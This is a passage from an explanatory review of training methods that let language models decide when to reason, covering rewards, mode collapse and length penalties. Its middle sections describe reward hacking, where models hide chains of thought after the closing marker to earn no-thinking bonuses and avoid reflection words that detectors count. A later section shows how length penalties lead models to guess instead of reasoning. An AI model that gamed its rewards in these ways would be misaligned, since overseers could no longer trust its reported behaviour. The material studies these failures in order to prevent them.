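Rewarding certainty from the start locked in the fine-tuned model's preference for no-thinking. Rewarding uncertainty throughout kept both modes in use, but the model thought more often on the easier set than on the harder one. Switching earlier from rewarding uncertainty to rewarding certainty reduced thinking on both sets and had little effect on accuracy.

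The corrections to $w$ also helped. When Wang and colleagues used only the ratio of the two accuracies, the model used thinking mode on 39.9% of ChartQA questions and 83.4% of OCR-Reasoning questions, and was about one point less accurate on each.

### Penalties and loss masking in AdaCoT

*AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, relies on labels to identify which questions need reasoning, instead of discovering this through training. A 15-billion-parameter model labelled each training question using written criteria, such as its complexity and how much reasoning it seemed to require. The researchers then trained a 150-billion-parameter model with one penalty for skipping reasoning on questions labelled as needing it and another for reasoning on the rest. They tried four settings and tested each on 15 benchmarks and on 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of them labelled as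 needing reasoning.

| Penalty for skipping | Penalty for overuse | Average benchmark score | Thinking on benchmarks | Thinking on everyday prompts that need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 59.7% | 43.1% | 32.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 62.8% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 64.3% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 64.4% | 67.7% | 37.0% |

A comparable model that always reasoned scored 65.0%. The penalties controlled the amount of reasoning fairly well on the benchmarks but not on everyday prompts. Between the last two settings, the penalty for overuse fell, which should have encouraged reasoning. The model reasoned slightly more on the benchmarks, but its use of reasoning fell by almost half on everyday prompts that needed it.

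AdaCoT also addresses one-sided training data, a cause of collapse that the other methods mostly don't address. Its reinforcement learning has two stages, first on mathematics and then on general questions. In the first stage, reasoning helps on almost every question, so the model learns to reason about everything. After ordinary training on mathematics, it reasoned on nearly all the everyday prompts, and its choices matched the labels only 50.6% of the time.

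Lou and colleagues prevented this by masking the loss at the decision token, the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning. The model still chooses a mode, but the trainer leaves that token out of the update, so the mathematics stage improves the answers without directly changing the choice. With masking, agreement with the labels was 81.3%, slightly above the 79.5% before reinforcement learning. Masking protects a choice the model has already learned but can't teach it a new one, so they used it only in the mathematics stage.

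On a sample of ByteDance's real traffic, the model with the second setting reasoned on 3.2% of requests from phones and 12.5% of requests from computers. Its responses were about 70% shorter than those of the model that always reasoned. These figures don't show how often reasoning would have improved the responses that skipped it.

### What each method needs

The remedies also differ in how much preparation and tuning they require.

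| Method | Main cause of collapse it removes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Thinkless | A mode token whose weight depends on length | A long and a short example answer to each fine-tuning question |
| AdaptThink | Groups that contain only one mode | Forced samples in both modes throughout training |
| Xu and colleagues | Weak mode tokens, and bonuses that penalise correct long answers | Example answers in both modes, and tuned weights |
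| Kim and colleagues | A growing lead for one mode | Fine-tuning in both modes, and an even mix of easy and hard questions |
| Three-mode router | Labels that don't affect behaviour, and a growing lead for one mode | Length limits and rewards chosen for the task |
| Switch-Reasoner | A growing lead for one mode | Extra answers in both modes to every training question |
| AdaThinking-E | Commitment to a mode before enough comparison | Fine-tuning in both modes, 16 answers per question and five tuned settings |
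| AdaCoT | One-sided training data | A label for every question |

### Does the model choose better than chance?

A simple calculation can separate a useful choice from a random one. Suppose a model scores $a_T$ when it always thinks and $a_N$ when it never does. If it thinks on a randomly chosen share $s$ of the questions, its expected score is

$$a_N + s\,(a_T - a_N)$$

A model that chooses well should score higher than this. The table shows the formula applied to published results. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also trained RouteLLM, a separate router that chooses between a thinking model and a no-thinking model.

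| Model and test set | Share with thinking | Always thinking | Never thinking | Expected from random choice | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 1.5B, fine-tuning only, MATH500 | 57.6% | 80.4% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| The same, AIME 2024 | 45.8% | 25.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| RouteLLM, 1.5B models, MATH500 | 18.4% | 80.4% | 60.4% | 64.1% | 76.7% |
| The same, AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 25.7% | 9.1% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
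| Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 31.8% | 91.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2024 | 21.9% | 54.0% | 21.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| AdaThinking-E, 7B, OCR-Reasoning | 61.9% | 26.1% | 21.7% | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| AdaCoT, second setting, 15 benchmarks | 53.3% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 62.8% |

Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned model used both modes about equally, but its accuracy was almost exactly what choosing between them at random would have produced. Counting how often it used each mode would not have revealed this problem. RouteLLM did much better than random choice on MATH500, but not on AIME.

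The comparison is fair only if training hasn't changed how well each mode works. It is fair for RouteLLM, which chooses between two finished models, but Kim and colleagues trained their models further after the single-mode tests. Exaone4's result could therefore come from better short answers instead of better choices. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by forcing their trained model into each mode. Letting it choose gave a score at least as high as either forced mode on all eight of their benchmarks. This is good evidence that its choices are useful, although it may have had little training in the modes it rarely uses.

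AdaCoT's result covers 15 very different benchmarks, so the model could beat chance just by recognising the kind of task, for instance by thinking on olympiad mathematics and not on trivia. When Lou and colleagues told the model to reason on every question, its score rose from 62.8% to 65.3%. When the model chose for itself, it scored 2.5 points lower but skipped the chain of thought on nearly half of the questions.

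The three-mode router can be compared in a similar way with random mixes of the single-mode models. On MATH500, a mix of the Short-only and Long-only models that averaged 2,811 tokens would score about 75.1%, while the router scored 78.2%. The router led the best such mix by about 1.7 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on AIME. Better choices may not explain the whole lead, because training the modes together may have improved the answers themselves.

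Accuracy within each mode also suggests that Kassenaar and colleagues' model was sending easier questions to the short modes. When the trainer forced the modes, Long was the most accurate and NoThink the least. After about step 50, when the model was choosing freely, this order reversed, whereas a random choice would have left Long ahead. However, Long responses also grew towards the overall limit of 16,384 tokens, and answers cut off at that limit may have contributed to Long's drop in accuracy.

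Researchers can also compare the model's choices of mode with difficulty ratings that it never received. In Kassenaar and colleagues' experiment, the use of Long rose steadily with difficulty across the five levels of MATH500. Shim and colleagues found the same pattern with When2Think, which used thinking on about 20% of Level 1 problems, more than 70% of Level 5 problems and every AIME problem.

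Not every model passes this test. Exaone4-1.2B thought on 25.5% of MATH500 problems but only 21.9% of the much harder AIME 2024, where its accuracy fell from 54.0% with constant thinking to 33.8%. Qwen3-1.7B, which had the same kind of training, raised its thinking rate from 31.8% on MATH500 to 93.8% on AIME 2024. But it barely beat chance at choosing which MATH500 problems to think on, while Exaone4 beat chance on both sets. A model can therefore think more often on a harder set without reliably picking out the problems that need it. Difficulty is only a rough guide to whether thinking would help.

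Testing on other data can show whether a model has learned something more general than the style of its training questions. The three-mode router's responses were almost as short as the NoThink-only model's on GSM8K and nearly as long as the Long-only model's on AIME. This suggests it adapted to both sets, although Kassenaar and colleagues didn't record which modes it used there. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on programming, where it used thinking on 54.7% of the problems and its accuracy fell from 49.5% to 35.4%. Much of that drop came from the fine-tuning stage, after which accuracy was only 30.2%.

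A router that passes these tests may still make choices far from the best possible. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods for choosing among separate language models on five benchmarks. Many reached similar accuracy, well below an ideal router that always picks a model able to answer the question. The routers captured broad patterns in what each model could do but did not predict which hard questions it would solve. Larger encoders, more data and further training raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points across eight routers.

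The paper suggests letting routers see part of an attempted answer, since some difficulties appear only once a model starts working. Lou and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive version of this idea, in which the model wrote a short assessment of the question before deciding whether to reason. Agreement with their labels rose from 79.5% to 85.8% after fine-tuning. They left the assessment out of the final system because it added tokens to every response, including the large majority that needed no reasoning.

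## Reasoning at length under a no-thinking label

The training program usually identifies the mode from the first token of a response, so a model can close the reasoning section immediately, reason for thousands of tokens in the answer, and still get the no-thinking bonus.

How much it gains depends on the rewards. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called AutoThink in *Learning When to Think*, which shares its main title with Kassenaar and colleagues' later paper. AutoThink's basic rewards are:

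| Mode | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | +1 | 0 |
| No-thinking | +2 | −1 |

Suppose a model solves a question 90% of the time with a chain of thought and 60% of the time without one. Thinking mode earns 0.9 on average. Answering without reasoning earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the model should think, as the designers intended. But if it writes the closing marker and then reasons as usual, it earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 for the same number of tokens. If reasoning works equally well after the marker, moving it there raises the reward on every question the model solves more than half the time. With AdaptThink's bonus of 0.05 for any no-thinking response, the move gains 0.05 on every question.

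### AutoThink's prompt and its three stages

AutoThink gets both modes by making a small change to the prompt, whereas AdaptThink forces samples into each mode. The prompt normally ends with the marker that opens the reasoning section, and Tu and colleagues add three dots and a line break after it. Without further training, the model then sometimes closes the section at once and sometimes writes a full derivation. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the change cut the average response on five mathematics sets from 10,633 to 7,453 tokens and lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 44.2%. The model skipped its reasoning about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, even when the prompt also asked it to decide by difficulty.

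Training in three stages is meant to turn this random switching into a useful choice. The first stage prevents mode collapse by balancing each batch. Let $z$ be the share of responses in thinking mode, and let

$$d = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 2(z - 0.5))\big)$$

A correct thinking answer then earns $1-d$ and a wrong one $-d$. If 80% of responses are in thinking mode, $d$ is 0.6, so a correct thinking answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, while no-thinking answers still earn +2 if correct and −1 if wrong. A matching rule lowers the no-thinking rewards when that mode dominates. Without the balancing, the model soon used thinking mode for everything. When Tu and colleagues instead added a reward for short correct answers, the model stopped using thinking mode.

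The balancing rule counts labels, so it also increases the reward for gaming. In the 80% example, a correct chain of thought receives a reward of 2 if it comes after the closing marker, but only 0.4 if it comes before.

The second stage removes the balancing and raises the limit on response length from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens to let the model improve its answers in each mode. The third stage adds a reward for brevity. The finished 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.7% on the five sets with 5,108 tokens per response, less than half the original model's number. Tu and colleagues list reward hacking among the method's limitations, because the model may put its reasoning after the closing marker.

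### The audit of released models

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an AutoThink model's response to a problem from AIME 2024. The response begins with the marker that closes the reasoning section, so the training program would class it as no-thinking. The model then works through the problem with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as it would in a chain of thought, before writing the closing marker again and giving the correct answer, 204. In training, this response would have earned a reward of +2, compared with +1 if the same reasoning had been inside the reasoning section.

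Gan and colleagues also measured how common such answers are. They ran the released versions of AutoThink, AdaptThink and Thinkless, all trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Minerva, AMC 2023 and Olympiad. The table also includes their own method, TNT (Thinking-Based Non-Thinking). The first two columns of figures are averages across the five sets, weighted equally.

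| Model | Tokens per no-thinking answer | Tokens per thinking answer | Tokens per no-thinking answer, AIME 2024 | No-thinking share, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, stage 1 | 5,876 | 9,712 | 10,845 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, stage 2 | 5,983 | 10,760 | 7,870 | 19.0% |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 2,570 | 7,413 | 4,537 | 13.3% |
| AdaptThink, no bonus | 3,246 | 8,294 | 5,468 | 11.3% |
| AdaptThink, bonus 0.02 | 4,103 | 7,856 | 6,549 | 42.9% |
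| AdaptThink, bonus 0.05 | 2,281 | 9,104 | 4,076 | 44.2% |
| Thinkless | 402 (three sets) | 8,761 | none | 0% |
| TNT | 837 | 6,736 | 995 | 1.7% |

After AutoThink's first training stage, its thinking answers on AIME 2024 averaged 11,976 tokens, and its no-thinking answers were only 9% shorter. The no-thinking answers were also nearly twice as long as the untrained model's answers, which averaged 5,793 tokens when Tu and colleagues forced that model to skip its reasoning on the same problems. The comparison is imperfect because the trained model chose which problems to label as no-thinking.

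Tu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by forcing the finished AutoThink model into no-thinking mode on every question. Over the five sets they used, it averaged 4,722 tokens and 50.9% accuracy, compared with 5,408 tokens and 52.1% with the standard prompt. The original model had averaged 2,528 tokens and 37.5% when forced to skip its reasoning. After training, the label therefore made little difference to length or accuracy.

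The evidence on AdaptThink is mixed. Zhang and colleagues checked for hidden reasoning by searching its no-thinking answers for words such as "Wait". These words appeared in 7.9% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, compared with 8.2% for the original model in forced no-thinking mode. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.9% in the original to 4.2%. The answers they checked came mostly from easy problems, and the smaller model's averaged only 826 tokens. On the harder sets that Gan and colleagues used, its no-thinking answers averaged 2,281 tokens, so it may reason after the marker mainly when a problem requires it.

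Thinkless had the shortest no-thinking answers. Its supervised warm-up had trained it to write short answers before any reward depended on the label. Gan and colleagues put this warm-up at about two million examples, roughly 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning that followed. But Thinkless used its short mode for at most 5% of the answers on any of the five sets, so few of its answers could have contained reasoning under the wrong label.

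### A separate cap for each question

TNT limits the length of a no-thinking answer by comparing it with the thinking answers to the same question. The solution that follows a chain of thought should be about as long as a genuine direct answer. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average number of tokens after the closing marker in the sampled thinking answers. The cap is then

$$L = \begin{cases} 2\,\bar{h} & \text{if the samples include any thinking answers} \\ 1000 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

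The factor of 2 protects direct answers that happen to be somewhat longer than average. TNT uses the ellipsis prompt and AutoThink's basic rewards, with one addition for answers that exceed the cap:

| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | +1 | 0 |
| No-thinking, within the cap | +2 | −1 |
| No-thinking, over the cap | −2 | −2 |

An example from Gan and colleagues shows how the cap works. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) in lowest terms. From the inside out, the fractions are 10/3, 33/10 and 109/33, so the answer is 142. The original model wrote 1,342 tokens of reasoning and a 479-token solution. If every thinking-mode answer in a group had a solution of that length, the cap would be 958 tokens. TNT's trained model solved the problem in no-thinking mode with 579 tokens, so its reward would be +2. A model that moved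 all its reasoning past the closing marker would use 1,821 tokens, and its reward would be −2.

Suppose a group contains that direct answer, two correct thinking answers and the disguised one. AutoThink's rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so GRPO gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, and training makes the disguised answer more likely and the thinking answers less likely. TNT's rewards are 2, 1, 1 and −2, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67.

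A single cap for all questions would not work as well, because a chain of thought on an easy question can be shorter than a direct answer to a hard one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, complete thinking answers averaged 978 tokens on grade-school problems, while direct answers averaged 2,190 on AIME 2024. A cap of 1,500 tokens would therefore allow a typical chain of thought on the grade-school problems but reject a typical direct answer on AIME. TNT has the same weakness when it falls back on its 1,000-token cap, which it does whenever the model labels every sample for a question as no-thinking.

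Gan and colleagues attribute AdaptThink's hidden reasoning to a uniform cap of this kind. But the reward and settings that Zhang and colleagues describe include only a general limit of about 16,000 tokens on responses in either mode.

TNT also relies on the solution after a chain of thought containing no further reasoning, which isn't always true. Zhang and colleagues found words such as "Wait" in 9.5% of the smaller model's solutions. On the questions where AdaptThink skipped thinking, these solutions averaged 1,799 tokens, while the same model's forced no-thinking answers averaged 665. Doubling 1,799 gives a cap of about 3,600 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for hidden reasoning. A model could also loosen the cap by writing longer solutions in thinking mode, though TNT doesn't directly reward this.

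The cap nevertheless had a large effect. Gan and colleagues trained one model with it and one without, and counted how many no-thinking answers contained words associated with reasoning, averaged over three of the test sets:

| Training steps | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

Hidden reasoning was rare at first but became nearly universal as training continued, so someone who checked the model only after 100 steps would have found little of it.

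### Where TNT's savings come from

TNT shortened the average response on the five test sets from 12,736 to 5,893 tokens, a cut of about 54%, and raised accuracy from 37.0% to 41.0%. The paper's text gives the cut as 46.2%, but this is roughly the share of tokens that remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions unlike the training data, TNT roughly halved the average response from 17,343 to 8,803 tokens, while accuracy fell by one point. AdaptThink with its usual bonus did not shorten responses on GPQA Diamond.

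Most of TNT's token savings on mathematics came from shorter chains of thought. Its answers with thinking averaged 6,736 tokens, 6,000 fewer than the original model's. Skipping the chain of thought on some questions lowered the overall average by another 843 tokens, about an eighth of the total saving. That share is probably an overestimate, because the skipped questions were probably easier than average and would have needed less reasoning.

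TNT's rewards help explain why it so rarely skips thinking. If thinking solves a question with probability $p$, a direct answer within the cap earns a higher reward on average only if its accuracy is above $(1+p)/3$. On an easy question that thinking solves 90% of the time, the threshold is 63%, so the model can lose a lot of accuracy by answering directly and still earn more. When thinking works only 30% of the time, the threshold is 43%, so a direct answer would have to be more accurate than a reasoned one.

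The shorter chains of thought may have little to do with how TNT treats modes. The original model averaged 16,865 tokens on AIME 2024, but training capped responses at about 16,000, so the model had to become briefer to finish its answers. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other researchers trained from the same starting model without a choice of modes, averaged 6,612 tokens and 43.0% accuracy on the five sets. It was slightly more accurate than TNT and used only 12% more tokens, although it had a much larger training budget. When Gan and colleagues applied TNT to DeepScaleR, its average fell to 3,908 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.5%.

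Skipping thinking mattered more for the larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. TNT's version of this model used no-thinking mode for 14.3% of its answers on AIME 2024 and 58.3% on Minerva. By the same calculation, skipping accounted for up to 30% of its saving. Its no-thinking answers averaged 1,202 tokens, so the cap seems to have still worked when the model used the mode more often.

### Reasoning without "Wait"

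Gan and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of TNT's no-thinking answers on each test set contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". They treat this share as the probability of reward hacking, but a model can reason without using any of these words. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, an AutoThink model in no-thinking mode answers a problem about rotating a complex number. It starts with "Okay, so I need to find the point" and continues for 1,013 tokens with phrases like "Let me compute". The printed extracts read like a chain of thought but contain none of Gan and colleagues' three words.

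*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem on a larger scale. Qwen3-8B's no-thinking answers on AIME 2024 averaged 4,677 tokens but contained only 24 reflection words in total. A language model acting as judge classed 98% of them as containing reasoning. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three test sets, the figure ranged from 92% to 100%. Counting reflection words probably underestimates hidden reasoning, but the judge may overestimate it because its definition covered any chain of thought in the visible answer, which could include an ordinary worked solution.

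Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to no-thinking answers that contain hidden reasoning. If the reward relied on a list of words to detect such reasoning, the model could learn to avoid those words and keep reasoning. A length cap is harder to evade this way because it applies regardless of which words the model uses.

### Reward hacking or a labelling error?

The Aya example could be a labelling error. The training program treats an empty reasoning section as meaning no reasoning, which was already false before training began. On this view, the program has misclassified an answer that the model might have given anyway, and the model has not learned to exploit the bonus.

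Experiments without a mode bonus support part of this view. In the no-thinking experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which rewarded only correct answers, Qwen3-8B's responses grew longer and the average number of reflection words per response rose from 1.3 to 13.0. When Zhu and colleagues then tripled the change that training had made to the model's weights, 51% of responses contained a stray closing marker, typically about nine-tenths of the way through, where it would appear in thinking mode. The original model wrote none in 1,260 no-thinking responses, and the reward did not depend on the marker. The second marker in the Aya example may therefore have appeared because the model reverted to its thinking-mode behavior, rather than because of the bonus.

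Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much such habits contribute to accuracy. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the thinking and no-thinking modes, then reversed the shift that no-thinking training had caused along this direction. In nine trained models, this removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gained in training. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

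The audit of AdaptThink also gives no sign that a larger bonus leads to more hidden reasoning. The version with no bonus wrote longer no-thinking answers than the one with a bonus of 0.05, although the two versions skipped thinking on different questions. Gan and colleagues' test of the cap can't isolate the effect of the bonus, because both of their models received one for no-thinking. They would have needed a third model that could use either mode but received no bonus.

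Still, a labelling error during training affects what the model learns. An answer to the Aya question that reasons under the no-thinking label would receive twice the reward of an openly reasoned one, so training would make such answers more common. This counts as reward hacking under the looser definition, which doesn't require intent. The most likely explanation is that the outcome reward encourages reasoning in no-thinking mode because reasoning improves accuracy, and the bonus then makes the model choose that mode more often.

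If so, correcting the labels would remove the unearned bonus but not the tendency to reason after the marker. Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced that tendency through supervised training. They first taught a model to reason, then added a larger number of direct answers to different questions. Compared with standard training, this cut no-thinking answers on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens with little change in accuracy. Later reinforcement learning for accuracy could lengthen the answers again, as it did with Qwen3-8B. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes part of the problem to parameters that both modes share, and separates the modes in the model's architecture. Its no-thinking answers were shorter and more accurate than those of models that relied on training alone.

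## Short answers that no longer solve the problem

A length term lowers the reward with each token. If it counts the whole response, a model gains nothing by moving its reasoning past the closing marker, but it does gain by leaving reasoning out. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, test a simple version alongside several others. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ tokens of reasoning and a limit $L$ of 8,192, the reward is

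$$r = c - 0.3\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

A right answer earns 0.96 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.71 after 8,000.

Training with such a term usually shortens responses, but the average length doesn't show what the model has left out. It may have dropped repetition, as AdaptThink's model did on the problem about the two cars. It may have dropped steps that only harder problems need, which lowers accuracy on difficult test sets but not on easy ones. It may also have started guessing instead of reasoning.

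In a single training run, a model can first learn to reason briefly with little loss of quality, then stop reasoning almost entirely and get worse. The RecGPT-Mobile team's *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from recent activity. Trained for quality alone, it scored 73.2% with a median of 62 reasoning tokens. With a length penalty that applied regardless of quality, it scored 72.8% with only 6 tokens early in training. By the end, only 0.2% of its responses contained any reasoning, and its score had fallen to 64.8%, slightly below where it had started.

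Part of the saving was real, however. When the penalty applied only to good answers, and only to length above a fixed budget, the model ended at 74.0% with 42 tokens. A version with a separate budget for each input reached 78.6% with 14 tokens.

### When guessing earns more than trying

Suppose a model can either reason for 8,000 tokens or guess after 200. The table compares the average reward for each choice on three invented questions. The "every answer" columns use the formula above. The "right answers only" columns use $c + 0.3\,c\,(1-\ell/L)$, which adds a bonus for brevity to right answers and gives wrong answers 0.

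| Chance of being right: reasoning / guessing | Every answer: reasoning | Every answer: guessing | Right answers only: reasoning | Right answers only: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 2% | −0.19 | +0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 60% / 20% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 95% / 80% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

A penalty on every answer makes guessing the better choice on the hardest question, even though reasoning is five times as likely to succeed. Reasoning raises the chance of success by only 0.08 but incurs 0.29 in penalties whether or not it works, so a model that is usually wrong does better by answering quickly.

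GRPO strengthens this incentive when every answer in a group is wrong. Such a group normally produces no update, but with a length penalty, a 200-token guess grouped with seven wrong 8,000-token answers gets an advantage of +2.65, however small the penalty. In the Python experiment by Singh and colleagues, more than half of the groups were entirely wrong. With a length penalty, nearly all of those groups would have trained the model to give up.

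Rewarding brevity only in correct answers removes this incentive. All wrong answers then earn the same reward, so a group with only wrong answers again produces no update, and on the hardest question reasoning earns more than guessing.

The formula still allows a large loss of accuracy on easy questions. With these numbers, training favours guessing whenever its accuracy is more than about 78% of the accuracy with reasoning. Guessing can therefore lose about 2 percentage points on a question that reasoning solves 10% of the time, but 21 points on one that reasoning solves 95% of the time. When every answer in a group is right, the formula also still favours the shortest one, and it sets no minimum length.

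### The June 2026 comparison of reward designs

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem and up to 1,200 steps. They varied only the reward. The table gives results on MATH500. In the table, $\beta$ is the weight of an additional length signal on wrong answers.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
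| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Brevity bonus for right answers only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| The same bonus, β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| The same bonus, β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| The same bonus, β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |
| GRPO+LP: penalty on every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| GRPO-LEAD | 55.8% | 1,005 |
| ReCut | 65.6% | 943 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

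Every design that Lee and colleagues class as penalising the length of wrong answers collapsed. They conclude that these penalties are the main cause of collapse. They also conclude that a correct-only reward is necessary to prevent it but not sufficient, since one of the two runs with that reward also collapsed.

The collapses are clear, but the explanation is doubtful. According to the paper's formulas, only GRPO+LP favours short wrong answers. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length. ReCut and the three $\beta$ rewards punish short wrong answers *more* than long ones, which should discourage giving up. The paper's mathematical argument uses a penalty that grows with length instead, so the formulas may be misprinted. If the formulas are right, the collapsed designs share a fixed reward for shortening right answers, which the collapsed correct-only run also had.

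There were also few runs. In the test that varied only $\beta$, four of five collapsed. If all five had been equally likely to survive, there would still have been a 40% chance that the survivor was one of the two correct-only runs.

Advantages stay bounded as the wrong answers in a group approach the same length, because the differences shrink along with the standard deviation. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9, contrary to Lee and colleagues' further claim that advantages grow without limit. However, the pressure to be brief doesn't fade as the lengths converge, which may be harmful enough over hundreds of steps.

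Even the surviving correct-only run did poorly outside MATH500. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, was 33.2%, compared with 55.3% for the original model and 30% to 33% for GRPO+LP, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut. It had kept enough reasoning to solve the easier problems but lost steps that the harder ones needed.

ACOER, the remedy that Lee and colleagues propose, also rewards brevity only in correct answers, but it starts that reward at a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.3. It raises the weight gradually while accuracy holds and cuts it when accuracy drops by two points or more. It also measures length against a budget that tracks the average length of recent correct answers. On OlympiadBench, the ACOER model matched the original's accuracy with 46% fewer tokens. On the hardest fifth of the MATH500 difficulty scale, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. These results come from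 one training run, which is weak evidence of stability, because the simpler correct-only reward was stable in one run and failed in the next.

### Why hard questions get the wrong signal

A correct-only reward can still misjudge hard questions, because GRPO compares right answers with a group average that includes the wrong ones. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of $1-\gamma\ell$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right and their average length is $\bar\ell$, a right answer of length $\ell_i$ has an advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, of

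$$A_i = \left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar\ell\right)$$

The formula compares $\ell_i$ with only a fraction of the average length. Suppose two of eight answers to a hard problem are right, with 4,000 and 12,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. The right answers average 8,000 tokens, but the formula compares each with 2,000. The shorter one gets +0.55, the longer one −0.25, and the six wrong answers −0.05 each. Training therefore discourages the longer right answer more strongly than the wrong ones.

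Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline and describe it as an exaggerated penalty on length. But the two right answers differ by 0.8, which is exactly the intended penalty for 8,000 extra tokens. The benefit of being right shrinks instead. Right answers have an average advantage of $(1-n/G)(1-\gamma\bar\ell)$, so correctness keeps only 20% of its usual weight when they average 8,000 tokens, compared with 90% on an easy question with 1,000-token answers.

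A fixed penalty per token also does not adjust for difficulty. Peng and colleagues propose DDCA, which compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the length term by the share of answers that are correct. If two of eight answers are correct, the length term shrinks to a quarter of its full size.

They tested each part of the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The full method scored 26.5% on AIME 2025 with 9,616 tokens. Without the scaling by difficulty, accuracy fell to 21.9%, the same as before training. Without the separate comparison among right answers, accuracy was 25.4% and responses grew to 11,111 tokens. The scaling seems to have protected accuracy, while the separate comparison mostly saved tokens. The longer responses without the separate comparison are unexpected, because an exaggerated penalty should have shortened them.

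The plain linear penalty in the same experiment hurt accuracy mostly on easy problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.2% to 76.1% as responses shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 21.9% to 23.3%. Training without a length penalty raised accuracy on both, to 85.1% and 25.0%. This fits the last row of the table of guesses, where the model can lose many points of accuracy and still earn more reward.

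### Charging for steps instead of whole answers

A penalty on total length treats a decisive step and a third re-check alike. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such steps by dividing the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measuring how much each one raises the model's own probability of the known correct answer. Most steps add little to that probability, and only 4% add much.

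Their method, SWAP, sets the target length for each question to the median length of the right answers in the group. A right answer that exceeds the target gets a penalty proportional to the excess, and most of the penalty falls on the steps that added least. They compared SWAP with other penalties on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows accuracy and average tokens.

| Penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
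|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7%; 12,571 | 23.5%; 12,247 |
| Step rewards without a length penalty | 32.5%; 8,027 | 24.3%; 7,602 |
| Fixed charge for every step | 25.2%; 3,264 | 20.6%; 2,702 |
| Excess length, spread evenly over steps | 32.9%; 6,568 | 25.4%; 6,163 |
| Excess length, mostly on low-value steps (SWAP) | 33.9%; 4,915 | 23.3%; 4,627 |

The fixed length penalty produced by far the shortest answers but left the model less accurate than before training. It favors shorter answers no matter how short they already are, whereas the penalties on excess length apply only to answers longer than the median for their question. Spreading the excess-length penalty evenly across steps was about as accurate as SWAP over the two sets, which have only 30 problems each, so SWAP's weighting by step mainly cut token use by a further quarter.

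This measure can make the groundwork of a long derivation look worthless. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by crediting each token with the rewards of all later steps. They also found that accuracy on AIME dropped sharply when the step rewards had more than about 0.4 times the weight of the outcome reward.

### A bonus for thirty words or fewer

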